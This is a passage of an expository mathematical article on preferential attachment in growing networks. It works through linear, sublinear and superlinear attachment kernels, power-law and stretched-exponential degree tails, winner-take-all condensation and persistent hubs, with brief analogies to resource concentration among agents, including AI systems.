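# Linear, sublinear and superlinear preferential attachment, and winner-take-all condensation

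## Growing networks, attachment kernels and what they stand for

Preferential attachment is a process of network growth in which new members arrive one after another and link to existing members with a probability that rises with the number of links those members already have. Network scientists use it to explain why a few web pages, scientific papers and people have thousands of connections while most have a handful. The outcome depends on how steeply the probability rises. If it rises more slowly than the number of links, no member gets far ahead. If it rises in direct proportion, a few large hubs appear among many small members. If it rises faster than that, a single member ends up with nearly all the links. Researchers have long used the same arithmetic to model incomes, and it also bears on the newer question of whether AI agents that compete for money, computing power or attention would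 stay roughly level or fall far behind one leader.

### Nodes, links and kernels

A network consists of nodes, which stand for its members, and links, each of which joins two nodes. A node's degree, k, is the number of links it has. The degree distribution, N_k, is the number of nodes with degree k. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks* (2001), the physicists Krapivsky and Redner draw an example with one node of degree 5, one of degree 3, two of degree 2 and six of degree 1. The ten nodes are joined by nine links, and their degrees add up to 18 because each link is counted at both ends.

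The basic growth process adds one node per step and links it to one existing node. The new node starts with degree 1, and the degree of the node it links to rises by one. After t steps there are about t links, so the degrees sum to about 2t and the average degree is close to 2. This holds whatever rule new nodes use to choose where to link, because the rule affects only how the links are distributed among the nodes.

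The attachment kernel, A_k, expresses that rule as the weight with which a newcomer picks a node of degree k. A node's probability of getting the next link is its weight divided by the sum of all the nodes' weights, so only the ratios of weights matter. Theorists most often study kernels of the form A_k = k^γ, where γ is the kernel exponent. At γ = 0, every node is equally likely to get the next link. At γ = 1, the kernel is linear, and a node with ten times as many links as another is ten times as likely to get the next one. With a sublinear kernel of γ = 1/2, it is about three times as likely, and with a superlinear kernel of γ = 2, it is a hundred times as likely.

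### One step by hand

In a network of four nodes, three each have a single link to the fourth, the leader, so the leader has degree 3 and the others have degree 1. A fifth node then joins and links to one of them. For γ = 2, the leader's weight is 3² = 9 and the other three have weight 1 each, so the leader's chance of getting the link is 9/12, or 75%. The table gives the same calculation for other exponents, along with the leader's chance one step later, which depends on which node got the link.

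| γ | Leader's weight / total weight | Leader's chance of this link | Its chance of the next one, if it gets this link | Its chance of the next one, if it misses this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 4 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 1.73 / 4.73 | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| 1 | 3 / 6 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 9 / 12 | 75% | 80% | 56% |

The fourth column shows how gaining a link changes the leader's chance of gaining the next one. With γ = 1/2 the chance falls, because the new node also competes for links and the leader's extra link does not make up for that. With γ = 1 the chance stays the same, and with γ = 2 it rises. If the leader keeps gaining links until it has 100 links to 100 nodes of degree 1, its chance of gaining the next one is 9% for γ = 1/2, still 50% for γ = 1, and 99% for γ = 2.

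The last column shows that luck matters early. Even at γ = 2, if one new node links to a node other than the leader, that node gains a second link and the leader's chance of receiving the next link falls from 75% to 56%. A steep kernel favours the node with the most links, but which node that is can still change in the first few steps.

### A century of the same idea

The idea began in biology with Yule's *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution* (1925), which sought to explain why most genera contain very few species while a few contain a great many. Yule assumed that every species has the same chance of producing a new one in a given time, so that a genus of twenty species gains new ones twenty times as fast as a genus of one. He also assumed that new genera keep appearing. He admitted that equal and constant chances were unlikely to fit the facts, but used them for simplicity. Even so, his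 calculated distributions had the shape of the real ones, which lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, usually up to genera of about 30 species. Simon, in *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955), proposed a shared probability mechanism for five kinds of data: word frequencies, papers per scientist, city populations, incomes and species per genus. He cautioned that sharing a mechanism doesn't imply any other connection, since one urn scheme describes both horse-kicks in the German army and blood cells on a slide, and nobody thinks the two are otherwise related. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), developed the theory for scientific citations and remarked that a millionaire gets extra income "faster and easier than a beggar".

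The name "preferential attachment" came with Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). They reported a common pattern, a power law, in the degree distributions of film-actor collaborations, the web, the power grid of the western United States and scientific citations, and they argued that growth plus a linear kernel was enough to produce it. They also tried other exponents in simulation and noted that only the linear one gave the pattern, but they took that no further. In 2000 Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, let γ take any value from zero upwards and worked out what follows in each case. Much of the linear theory was by then old. Bornholdt and Ebel, in *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model*, combined Simon's model with a measurement of internet growth and got the web's exponent right, at 2.1. Simkin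 and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis* (2006), needed a whole review to list the rediscoveries, a model of income distribution among them. (Willis was the botanist whose data Yule set out to explain.)

The papers use different notation. Barabási and Albert write α for the kernel exponent and γ for the exponent of the degree distribution, which Krapivsky and colleagues call ν.

### Tails, hubs and condensation

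The tail of a degree distribution describes the best-connected nodes. A power-law tail falls as k^(-ν), where k is the degree and ν is the tail exponent. A larger ν means fewer large hubs. The distinctive property of a power law is that doubling the degree always divides the number of nodes by the same factor. For ν = 3 the factor is eight, whether the step is from 10 links to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. City sizes follow a similar pattern, with many towns, fewer cities, a handful of giants, and no natural cutoff in size.

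A thin tail falls faster than any power law. Human height is the usual example, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person. When new nodes choose uniformly among existing nodes (γ = 0), the number of nodes with k links halves each time k rises by one, which is a plain exponential. Sublinear kernels (0 < γ < 1) give a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than a plain exponential but still faster than any power law.

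The degree distribution has a much heavier tail under the linear kernel than under uniform choice. For a network of a million nodes, the formulas of Krapivsky and colleagues give a largest degree of about 20 under uniform choice and roughly 1,400 under the linear kernel. About 200 nodes have a hundred or more links in the linear case, compared with none under uniform choice.

Condensation, unlike a heavy tail, means that one node, the dominant node, holds a share of all links that does not shrink to zero as the network grows. A node's share is the fraction of links that have it at one end. Physicists call the dominant node the gel node, because a liquid sets into a gel when one giant molecule takes up a finite fraction of the material. A condensed network resembles an airline that flies every route through a single airport. With a superlinear kernel, the dominant node's share approaches 1.

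A very large hub is not necessarily a sign of condensation. Krapivsky and colleagues cite a set of 783,339 scientific papers with 6,716,198 citations, in which the most cited paper had 8,904. That is about a thousand times the average, but only 0.13% of the total. Under the linear kernel, the largest hub keeps gaining links, but its share of the total falls because its degree grows only as the square root of the network's size. If the network grows a hundredfold, the largest hub has ten times as many links and a tenth of its earlier share.

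The best evidence for telling these cases apart is whether the leader's share of the links shrinks as the network grows. A single snapshot is not enough, especially if the network is small. In the ten-node example above, the leader touches five of the nine links, or 56%, which is almost no evidence about γ.

### What lies behind a kernel

A kernel may describe how a network grows even if newcomers don't count everyone's links or prefer popular nodes. The NetLogo Models Library's *Preferential Attachment*, a teaching version of the linear model, picks an existing link at random and then takes the node at one of its ends. A node with k links is therefore chosen k times as often as a node with one, without the program comparing degrees.

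Krapivsky and Redner give a more lifelike case, modelled on how people lazily put together a list of references. A newcomer picks an existing node uniformly at random. With probability 1 − r it links there. With probability r it links instead to that node's "ancestor", the node to which the first one attached when it arrived, much as an author copies a reference out of a paper already in hand. Now take a node of degree k in a network of N nodes. One of its links is the one it made on arrival, so k − 1 later nodes point to it. Its chance of getting the new link is

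(1 − r)/N + r(k − 1)/N.

This increases linearly with k. At r = 1/2 it equals k/(2N), which is exactly the linear kernel, even though no step in the process uses a node's degree or selects for popularity.

Vazquez's book *Local network growth* (2026) has as its theme that preferential attachment is "a macroscopic perception" of rules that operate locally. A rule that picks a random node and then moves to one of its neighbours favours nodes with many links. It also produces clusters and communities, which an attachment kernel alone leaves out.

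An exposure rule determines which options a chooser sees, and a choice rule determines how it picks among them. The kernel is the combined result. In the copying example, the kernel comes entirely from the exposure rule, because the chooser is indifferent among the options it sees. But a chooser who sees every node and weighs them by degree would produce the same γ. We therefore cannot tell from a measured γ whether popularity attracted the choosers or merely put some options in front of them more often. Anyone who wants to change the outcome needs to know which, since changing what choosers see and changing what they prefer are separate interventions. The power-law tail is even weaker evidence. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often take the tail itself as proof of preferential attachment because they have come to associate the two.

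### From links to resources

These models have long been connected to wealth. Simon's list included incomes, and Barabási and Albert end their paper by suggesting that similar mechanisms could explain social and economic disparities, since people base decisions on information that is biased towards the more visible, richer nodes. In the resource reading, a node is an agent (a person, a firm, an AI system), a link is a unit of some resource, and the degree k is the number of units the agent holds. A new agent arrives at every step, bringing a new unit for which the existing agents compete. The kernel exponent then measures how much an agent's present holdings improve its odds of getting the next unit.

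Every link has two ends, so each step adds one unit to the agent that wins the link and one to the newcomer, which serves as a starting endowment. Under a superlinear kernel, the dominant node is at one end of nearly every link but holds only about half of all units, or about t of the 2t units added in t steps. The newcomers hold the other half, mostly one unit each. "Winner take all" therefore means that the winner takes nearly all the units that were open to competition.

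The translation can break down in three places.

Nodes keep the links they receive, so a paper's degree counts every citation it has ever received. Money and computing time, by contrast, are useful largely because their owner can give them up for something else, so an agent's stock is what it has received minus what it has spent. Two agents with the same lifetime receipts can have very different stocks, and it is not obvious whether the kernel should use receipts or stock. Treating degree as a resource fits best where use does not consume the resource, as with reputation, followers or citations.

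In the basic models, a node's degree can rise from k to k + 1 but never fall. Yule set extinction aside, and Krapivsky and Redner list the deletion of nodes and links among the processes that their basic model disregards. Price was explicit that this was a choice. He compared his process with the Pólya urn, in which a fixed set of competitors, such as red and black balls, compete for each new unit with chances that depend on what they already hold, so a draw that goes to black lowers red's chances. Price wanted a process in which lack of success is a "non-event" that carries no penalty. This suits uncited papers better than firms, which lose customers, pay taxes and go bankrupt. Such losses can slow concentration, as a tax on large holdings does, or speed it up, as when a leader can seize its rivals' units.

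Every step adds a competitor. In the example worked by hand, the leader with γ = 1/2 won a link, but its chances still fell because of the newcomer. Many contests over resources have no steady supply of new entrants, and the same few agents may compete for a long time. Price noted that without newcomers his whole population would drift towards ever higher counts, and Barabási and Albert found that their power law did not last when they held the number of nodes fixed. Krapivsky and colleagues found the threshold at γ = 1 for a population that gains a member with every link, so that threshold does not necessarily apply to a closed group.

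## The linear kernel and its power-law tail

The linear kernel, A_k = k, is exactly at that threshold and is the easiest interesting case to solve. Krapivsky and colleagues solved it by working out how the number of nodes with each degree changes when a new node arrives.

### The rate equation

If a newcomer links to a node of degree k − 1, that node now has degree k, and N_k rises by one. If the newcomer links to a node of degree k, that node moves up to k + 1, and N_k falls by one. The newcomer itself adds one to N_1. Multiplying each change by its probability gives the rate equation:

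dN_k/dt = [A_(k−1) N_(k−1) − A_k N_k] / A + δ_(k1)

t is the number of arrivals, and A is the total weight of all nodes. The term A_(k−1) N_(k−1)/A is the chance that the new link goes to a node of degree k − 1, since there are N_(k−1) such nodes and each has weight A_(k−1). The term A_k N_k/A is the chance that the link goes to a node of degree k. The term δ_(k1), which is 1 when k = 1 and 0 otherwise, accounts for the new node, which arrives with degree 1.

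We can check the equation on the four-node network from the hand calculation. It has three nodes of degree 1 and one of degree 3, so the total weight under the linear kernel is 6. The equation predicts that N_1 changes by 1 − 3/6 = +1/2, N_2 and N_4 each rise by 1/2, and N_3 falls by 1/2. These averages are correct because the new node links to the degree-3 node half the time and to a degree-1 node the other half.

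The equation describes averages over all possible histories. For common degrees, the number of nodes in any one history usually stays close to the average. Krapivsky and Redner (2023), in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection*, calculate that under uniform choice a network of a million nodes has 500,000 one-link nodes, give or take about 300. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) contains a proof that the proportions of nodes with each degree also settle to fixed values under the linear kernel, and *Random Trees and General Branching Processes* extends the result to more general weights. Averages are a poorer guide to the highest-degree node, because each history has only one such node.

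### Solving it for A_k = k

Under the linear kernel, a node's weight is its degree, so the total weight A is the sum of all degrees, or 2t after t arrivals. For one-link nodes the rate equation becomes

dN_1/dt = 1 − N_1/(2t).

Suppose that one-link nodes make up a constant fraction n_1 of the network, so that N_1 = n_1 t. Then the left side is n_1 and the right side is 1 − n_1/2, which gives n_1 = 2/3. For two-link nodes, the same substitution gives n_2 = (n_1 − 2n_2)/2, so n_2 is a quarter of n_1, or 1/6. For every k from 2 upwards the pattern is

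n_k = n_(k−1) × (k − 1)/(k + 2).

To get from n_1 to n_k, we therefore multiply 2/3 by 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Most of the numerators and denominators cancel, leaving

n_k = 4 / [k(k + 1)(k + 2)].

When k is large, the three factors in the denominator are almost equal, so n_k is close to 4/k³ and the tail exponent ν is 3. The table compares this distribution with the uniform case, where n_k = 2^(−k), for a million nodes.

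| Degree | Nodes with that degree, linear kernel | Nodes with that degree, uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666,667 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 166,667 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 19,048 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 3,030 | 977 |
| 20 | 433 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 |

The linear kernel produces more nodes with low degree and more with high degree, and fewer in between. The average degree is 2 in both columns, so the hubs' extra links come at the expense of nodes that would otherwise have had about two to six. The average squared degree, however, has no finite limit under the linear kernel, so the standard deviation of the degrees keeps rising as the network grows, and its value for one network is a poor guide to its value for a larger one.

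### The largest hub after a million arrivals

The formula for n_k can be split into a difference: 2/[k(k + 1)] − 2/[(k + 1)(k + 2)]. When we add up the fractions for all degrees above k, each term cancels against the next, and the fraction of nodes with more than k links comes out as

2 / [(k + 1)(k + 2)].

In a network of a million nodes, the average number of nodes above degree k is a million times this fraction. It drops to one when (k + 1)(k + 2) is two million, at k ≈ 1,413, which gives the earlier estimate of 1,400 links for the largest hub. That hub has about 0.07% of the two million link ends and is connected to 0.14% of the links.

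In simulations, the leader's degree is somewhat higher than the estimate of 1,400. Godrèche, Grandclaude and Luck (2009), in *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks*, grew a million networks of 100,000 nodes each. They found that the leader's average degree approaches 2.00 or 2.16 times the square root of the number of nodes, depending on how the first few nodes start out. For a million nodes that is 2,000 to 2,160 links, or about 0.1% of link ends. That estimate of 1,400 is the degree that one node exceeds on average, which is not quite the leader's average degree, and it ignores the tendency of older nodes to have more links. The leader's degree also varies widely between networks, with a standard deviation of about a third of its mean.

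The square-root growth that shrinks the leader's share follows from the linear kernel. A node with k links gains the next one with probability k/(2t), so on average its degree grows by a fraction 1/(2t) per arrival. The total number of links grows by a fraction 1/t, twice as fast, so the node's degree grows on average as the square root of the total. The leader's degree therefore grows without limit even as its share of the links falls towards zero. For example, a leader with 2,000 links among a million nodes still gains about one link every thousand arrivals.

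The factor of one half arises because each newcomer keeps one of the two link ends its arrival adds. In the resource interpretation, established agents keep their positions relative to one another on average, but their shares of the total all shrink as new agents arrive. This argument no longer applies if new agents stop arriving.

### Why early arrivals lead

A node that arrives at step i starts with one link, and its average degree at time t is about √(t/i). After a million arrivals, node 100 has about 100 links on average, node 10,000 has about 10, and node 500,000 has about 1.4.

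Krapivsky and Redner derived the full degree distribution for nodes of a given age. The chance of having degree k is p(1 − p)^(k−1), where p = √(i/t). This is a geometric distribution, which has a thin tail. Node number 100, for example, has about two chances in a billion of reaching 2,000 links. The power law appears only when we combine nodes of all ages, because a few very old nodes have high average degrees and many young ones have low averages.

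The node with the most links is thus usually one of the earliest. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems*, simulated 100,000 networks that began with three nodes, the first of which was linked to the other two. The final leader was one of the ten earliest nodes in about 90% of cases and came from outside the first thirty in fewer than 1%. The first node led from start to finish in about 28%. If new nodes instead choose where to attach uniformly at random, the chance of an unbroken lead approaches zero as the network grows.

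Even among the earliest nodes, degree also depends on luck. In a network that starts as a single linked pair, each node can expect about 1,130 links after a million arrivals. If the first newcomer links to one of them, that node's expected degree rises to about 1,500. This one early link raises the expected degree by a third, and the advantage persists because the linear kernel preserves, on average, the ratios between old nodes' degrees.

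Eventually the order of the nodes by degree becomes permanent. *A random walk among random graphs* gives a proof of Móri's theorem that each node's degree divided by √n, where n is the size of the network, converges to a random limit, and that no two nodes have the same limit. One node therefore becomes a persistent hub, meaning that from some moment on it always has the highest degree. Krapivsky and Redner thought from their simulations that the number of different leaders kept growing slowly with the size of the network, but Godrèche and colleagues found in theirs that it levelled off at about two, which fits the theorem. The average number of lead changes keeps rising, though very slowly. In a few simulated histories, two nearly equal nodes swap the lead dozens of times, up to a maximum of 63.

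### How the smallest nodes set the exponent

The kernel A_k = k gives the exponent ν = 3, but kernels that differ from it slightly give other exponents, even if they are linear for large k.

For a general kernel, let μ be the total weight divided by the number of nodes. The steps that solved the linear case now give

n_k = n_(k−1) × A_(k−1)/(μ + A_k).

If A_k grows like k, then when k is large, raising the degree k by one multiplies the fraction of nodes with that degree by roughly 1 − (1 + μ)/k. Repeating this produces a power law with exponent ν = 1 + μ. The exponent therefore depends on μ, the average weight per node, and most of the nodes in that average have low degree.

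The simplest variation is the shifted kernel, A_k = k + w, which adds the same amount to every node's weight. It arises if incoming links count for more or less than the one link a node made on arrival. The average weight is 2 + w, so ν = 3 + w. The shift must be greater than −1, or one-link nodes could never gain a link. With w = 1, the shift raises the weight of a hub with 1,000 links by a tenth of a percent, but it raises the network's total weight by half, so the hub's chance of getting the next link falls by about a third. The leader's degree then grows as the cube root of the network's size instead of the square root.

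Krapivsky and Redner also found that one altered weight is enough. Suppose that one-link nodes have weight α, while all others keep A_k = k. The average degree is still 2, so the average weight is

μ = 2 + (α − 1)n_1.

The rate equation for one-link nodes gives n_1 = μ/(μ + α). Substituting this into the line above and simplifying leaves μ(μ − 1) = 2α, and hence

ν = [3 + √(1 + 8α)] / 2.

At α = 1, ν is 3, the value for the purely linear rule. If one-link nodes are three times as attractive as the linear rule makes them (α = 3), ν rises to 4, and at α = 3/8 it falls to 2.5. Nodes with hundreds of links have the same weights in all three cases, but the number of such nodes differs greatly. Gabel and Redner (2012), in *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth*, call the linear power law "fragile" for this reason.

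Every asymptotically linear kernel of this model must give an exponent ν greater than 2. The average degree is the sum of k × n_k over all k, and it has to equal 2. If n_k falls as k^(−ν), that sum is finite only if ν is greater than 2. Both variations bring ν arbitrarily close to 2, as w approaches −1 or α approaches 0. A true tail exponent below 2 is evidence of some other process, such as one in which the number of links grows faster than the number of nodes.

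### Linear attachment without counting links

When newcomers redirect their links to a random node's ancestor with probability r, as in the example of the lazy author, a node of degree k gets the link with probability (1 − r)/N + r(k − 1)/N, which is the same as

(r/N) × (k + 1/r − 2).

This is a shifted linear kernel with w = 1/r − 2, so ν = 1 + 1/r. Simon derived the same exponent in 1955 by a different method. When the hub's degree k is large, its chance of receiving the next link is close to rk/N, so its degree grows as N^r. The table repeats the estimate that gave 1,400 links, again for a million nodes but with other values of r.

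| Chance of redirection, r | Equivalent shift, w | Tail exponent, ν | Largest degree, approximately | Its share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 5 | 130 | 0.01% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 285 | 0.03% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 1,400 | 0.14% |
| 2/3 | −1/2 | 2.5 | 6,800 | 0.7% |
| 4/5 | −3/4 | 2.25 | 20,000 | 2% |

All five rows have a kernel exponent of γ = 1, so knowing the exponent still leaves the leader's size uncertain by a factor of about 150 in this range alone. An exponent of 1 does imply that the leader's share shrinks as the network grows, though with r = 4/5 a hundredfold increase in network size only cuts that share to about 40% of what it was.

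Vazquez reaches a similar conclusion for readers who explore a literature by following references. How often they cite what they read and how fast the network grows affect the number of links but not the exponent ν, which depends only on how readers explore. The further they follow references before starting over, the closer ν gets to 2. If they start over constantly, the heavy tail disappears.

A different kind of copying occurs in biology, where a gene can duplicate. The copy at first interacts with the same partners as the original but then loses some of those interactions. A node with k partners has k chances to gain a link, because any of its partners may duplicate. *Duplication-divergence growing graph models* (2025) shows that the attachment rate becomes linear and the tail falls as k^(−3) in the limit where the copy loses nearly all its inherited links.

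### Is the linear case a coincidence?

If choosers compare nodes by popularity, there is no obvious reason for the exponent γ to be exactly 1. An exponent of 0.9 eventually gives a thin tail and 1.1 gives condensation, and nothing about weighing popularity favours 1 over either. Linear networks should therefore be rare if choosers behave this way.

With copying, a node of degree k can be reached directly or through any of the k − 1 nodes that link to it. Because there are k routes to the node, its chance of getting the next link rises linearly with k, for every constant r strictly between 0 and 1. A linear kernel is therefore a reasonable first guess for networks where newcomers follow existing links, but the exponent ν varies with r.

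Gabel and Redner show that redirection gives a sublinear kernel if its probability falls as the ancestor's degree rises, for example because newcomers tend to avoid crowded nodes. They also argue that no local redirection rule can give a superlinear kernel. There are at most k routes to a node of degree k, and a newcomer starts down each with probability 1/N, so the node's chance of getting the next link cannot exceed k/N. Letting newcomers go two steps back, to the ancestor's ancestor, doesn't make the kernel superlinear either. For the number of routes to rise faster than k, a hub linked to most of the network would need more followers of followers than there are nodes. They suggest that this is why empirical studies often report linear and sublinear attachment but seldom superlinear.

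Their bound is convincing for the kernel, but it limits concentration less than it seems to. A network of N nodes has about N links, so k/N is roughly the share of links that a node with k links has. Under the bound, a hub's expected share cannot grow, but it can stay constant. Under the strictly linear kernel, the hub's chance of receiving the next link is only half of k/N, so its share shrinks.

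A local rule that Krapivsky and Redner described in 2023 comes close to the bound. Each newcomer picks a random node and always links to one of that node's neighbours, chosen at random, instead of to its ancestor. If the random node's only link is to a hub, the newcomer links to the hub. If the random node is a hub with 1,000 links, each of its neighbours has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting the new link, so one-link nodes around hubs gain almost no links. In simulations, several hubs emerge, each linked to a fraction of all nodes that doesn't shrink as the network grows, and nearly every other node has one link. That amounts to condensation on several nodes at once without a superlinear kernel. A node's chance of getting a link depends on its neighbours' degrees as well as its own, so no kernel A_k fully describes the process.

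The tail exponent in these networks is about 1.57, below the floor of 2. *Anomalous scaling in redirection networks* (2026) treats this as an apparent paradox, because such a tail seems to imply an infinite average degree, yet the average in any tree is just under 2. The paradox is resolved because nodes with two or more links make up a shrinking share of the network. Their number grows only as about N^0.57, whereas the floor is derived by assuming that the number of nodes at each degree grows in proportion to N.

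Small changes to a local rule can also weaken hubs. *Preferential Attachment with Local Flexibility* (2025) starts from a rule under which a newcomer picks a node with probability proportional to its degree, then sometimes moves to a random neighbour. Moves into and out of each node balance, so the kernel stays exactly linear. But if moves slightly favour the lower-degree end of a link, the network can no longer sustain its largest hubs. The paper conjectures that ν is then at least 11/3, and simulations put it at about 3.7. In other simulations, the degree distribution never stabilises, and links gather around a few dominant nodes and their neighbours.

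Copying is therefore a good reason to expect kernels at or slightly below linear, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the leader will be. It is also hard to tell from the degree distribution whether a network's kernel is exactly linear. Krapivsky and colleagues note that for γ between about 0.8 and 1, the distributions look much alike up to 1,000 links.

Gabel and Redner's bound also assumes that newcomers start their search from a node picked uniformly at random. A newcomer who starts from a list of the most-linked nodes can reach the leader with a probability far above k/N, so the argument does not rule out a superlinear kernel for such newcomers.

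## The sublinear kernel and its thin tail

For γ between 0 and 1, the degree distribution has a thin tail instead of a power-law tail. The rate equation still applies, and it is easier to solve if we count the nodes with degree greater than k instead of those with degree exactly k.

### From the rate equation to a stretched exponential

Let F_k be the fraction of nodes with more than k links. A node joins this group when it has exactly k links and gains another. The chance that an arrival causes this is A_k n_k/μ, where μ is again the average weight per node. Once the proportions have settled, F_k must equal that chance. Since n_k is the difference between F_(k−1) and F_k, rearranging gives

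F_k = F_(k−1) × A_k/(A_k + μ).

Every node has at least one link, so F_0 = 1, and F_k is the product of A_j/(A_j + μ) for j from 1 to k. Krapivsky and Redner give the same solution in terms of n_k. The product is 2/[(k + 1)(k + 2)] for the linear kernel, where μ = 2, and 2^(−k) for uniform choice, where μ = 1.

For a sublinear kernel, the logarithm of F_k is minus the sum of ln(1 + μ/j^γ) for j from 1 to k. When j is large, μ/j^γ is small and the logarithm is close to μ/j^γ itself. These terms add up to about μk^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), so F_k falls roughly as

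exp[−μk^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)].

This is the stretched exponential. At γ = 1 the terms are μ/j, which add up to about μ ln k, and exponentiating −μ ln k gives the power law k^(−μ). For any γ below 1, even 0.99, the sum grows as a power of k instead of a logarithm. A power of k eventually outgrows any multiple of ln k, so the tail is thinner than that of any power law.

Krapivsky and Redner call the constant μ the amplitude. For a sublinear kernel, μ depends on the degree distribution, which itself depends on μ. The average degree determines its value. That average equals F_0 + F_1 + F_2 + ... and must be 2, so the terms from F_1 onwards must add up to 1. Krapivsky and Redner found no formula for the μ that satisfies this condition and solved for it numerically. As γ goes from 0 to 1, μ rises smoothly from 1 to 2, slowly near γ = 0 (about 1 + 0.51γ) and much faster near γ = 1 (about 2 − 2.41(1 − γ)).

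### The square-root kernel

At γ = 1/2, the terms from F_1 onwards add up to about 1.03 when μ = 1.30 and about 0.98 when μ = 1.35. They must add up to 1, so μ is close to 1.327. At that value, 57% of nodes have degree 1, compared with 50% under uniform choice and 67% under the linear kernel.

The same estimate as before puts the largest degree in a network of a million nodes at the k where F_k falls to one in a million. Multiplying out the product gives 48 links for γ = 1/2, compared with 20 under uniform choice.

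| Arrivals | Largest degree, γ = 0 | Largest degree, γ = 1/2 | Largest degree, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 43 |
| 1 million | 20 | 48 | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 96 | 44,700 |

Under the square-root kernel, the most connected node in a network of a million nodes is an endpoint of about 0.005% of the links. Making the network a thousand times larger only doubles the highest degree.

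Setting the stretched exponential equal to 1/N gives a general growth law for a network of N nodes:

largest degree ≈ [(1 − γ) ln N / μ]^(1/(1−γ)).

The leader's degree grows as a power of the logarithm of N. At γ = 1/2 it grows as the square of the logarithm, and at γ = 3/4 as the fourth power. Machta and Machta, in *Parallel Dynamics and Computational Complexity of Network Growth Models*, compare γ to temperature in physics and use the leader's share of the network to identify a change of phase. That share tends to zero as N grows for every γ below 1.

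The growth law predicts actual sizes poorly, though. For γ = 1/2 and a million nodes, it gives a largest degree of 27, not much more than half the correct figure, because it replaces ln(1 + x) with x. The next term in the expansion, −x²/2, multiplies F_k by about k^0.88, a large factor at these degrees. One more term matters each time γ falls below 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Close to γ = 1 the law fails completely. At γ = 0.9, it gives a largest degree of less than one for a million nodes, whereas the full product gives roughly 400. So a slightly sublinear kernel can still produce sizeable hubs in any network that people are likely to observe, even if their share would eventually vanish.

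### The rich still get more

A sublinear kernel still favors nodes with more links. At γ = 1/2, a node with 100 links is ten times as likely to get the next link as a node with one. But because it already has 100 times as many links, it grows only a tenth as fast in percentage terms.

Ignoring random fluctuations, a node's degree under the square-root kernel grows at the rate √k/(μt), so √k rises by 1/(2μ) for each unit of ln t, whatever the node's degree. Suppose two nodes have 4 and 9 links, with square roots 2 and 3. After the network has grown about two hundredfold, the square roots are 4 and 5, so the nodes have 16 and 25 links. The richer node's lead has grown from 5 links to 9, but the ratio of its degree to the other's has fallen from 2.25 to 1.56.

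Dereich and Mörters (2008) prove in *Random networks with sublinear preferential attachment* that every early node eventually follows the same growth curve. Banerjee and Bhamidi (2020) derive the leader's degree in *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks*. In both papers, the leader's degree follows that curve to a first approximation whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the ratio between the leader's degree and that of any given early node approaches 1. Under the linear kernel, the ratio settles at some other value, which depends on chance events early in the network's growth.

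Uniform choice (γ = 0) is oddly less equal by this measure. Banerjee and Bhamidi give the leader's degree as about ln n/ln 2 after n arrivals, while any particular early node has about ln n, so the leader stays about 44% ahead. Nodes gain links so slowly and so randomly that one of the many early nodes will always have gained unusually many.

### A second threshold at one half

Does the same node stay in the lead? The answer changes at γ = 1/2, where nothing dramatic happens to the degree distribution.

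Suppose that each node has an alarm that goes off at random, at a rate equal to the node's weight, and that the next link goes to whichever node's alarm sounds first. This leaves the attachment probabilities unchanged, because a node with twice the weight is twice as likely to be first. A node of degree k then waits 1/A_k on average for its next link, and the variance of that wait is 1/A_k². The variance of the total time it takes to reach a high degree is the sum

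1/A_1² + 1/A_2² + 1/A_3² + ...

If the sum converges, most of the randomness in a contest between two nodes comes early. The difference between their times settles at a fixed value, and one node eventually stays ahead. If the sum diverges, randomness keeps accumulating, so the difference wanders like a random walk and the two nodes swap places forever. For A_k = k^γ, the terms are 1/k^(2γ), so the sum converges when γ > 1/2 and diverges when γ ≤ 1/2.

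This argument compares two nodes, but a growing network keeps adding nodes that could take the lead. Dereich and Mörters dealt with that problem for a model in which each new node links to each existing node independently with probability f(k)/n, where f is the kernel, k is the existing node's number of incoming links and n is the number of nodes. A new node can therefore make several links or none. For concave kernels, which become less steep as k rises, they proved that a persistent hub exists if the sum converges and doesn't exist if it diverges. When it converges, only finitely many nodes ever hold the lead.

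Galashin (2013), in *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model*, used the more usual model, in which each newcomer makes a fixed number of links and chooses nodes in proportion to their weights. He proved that a persistent hub exists for every convex kernel that grows without limit. Among powers of k, that means γ of 1 or more, so the result does not cover the sublinear range. Banerjee and Bhamidi studied that range. In their model with one link per newcomer, the basic growth process used here, a persistent hub emerges when γ is between 1/2 and 1, but not when γ is 1/2 or less.

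They also let new nodes arrive with varying numbers of links. If the distribution of those numbers has a heavy enough tail, no node keeps the lead forever, even under a linear kernel, because occasionally a new node arrives with more links than the current leader has. If links are interpreted as resources, permanent leadership therefore depends on the resources new entrants bring as well as on γ.

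Below the threshold, the lead gradually passes to younger nodes. Under uniform choice, the leader's place in the order of arrival grows roughly as n^0.28. The leader is around the 50th node after a million arrivals and the 2,000th after a trillion, though the theorem gives only the order of magnitude. At γ = 1/2 the movement is far slower, roughly a power of ln n. Dereich and Mörters describe the same contrast by comparing two given nodes. The older one eventually has no better than an even chance of being ahead if the sum diverges, but it keeps some of its advantage forever if the sum converges.

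This would be hard to see in data. By the time a node has 50 links, the sum has reached 4.5 at γ = 1/2, where it grows without limit, and 3.3 at γ = 0.6, where it converges to 5.6. The largest node out of a million has only about 50 links at γ = 1/2, so it would be hard to tell the two exponents apart even from a long record of lead changes. The threshold describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to appear under sublinear kernels.

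### How far the criterion extends

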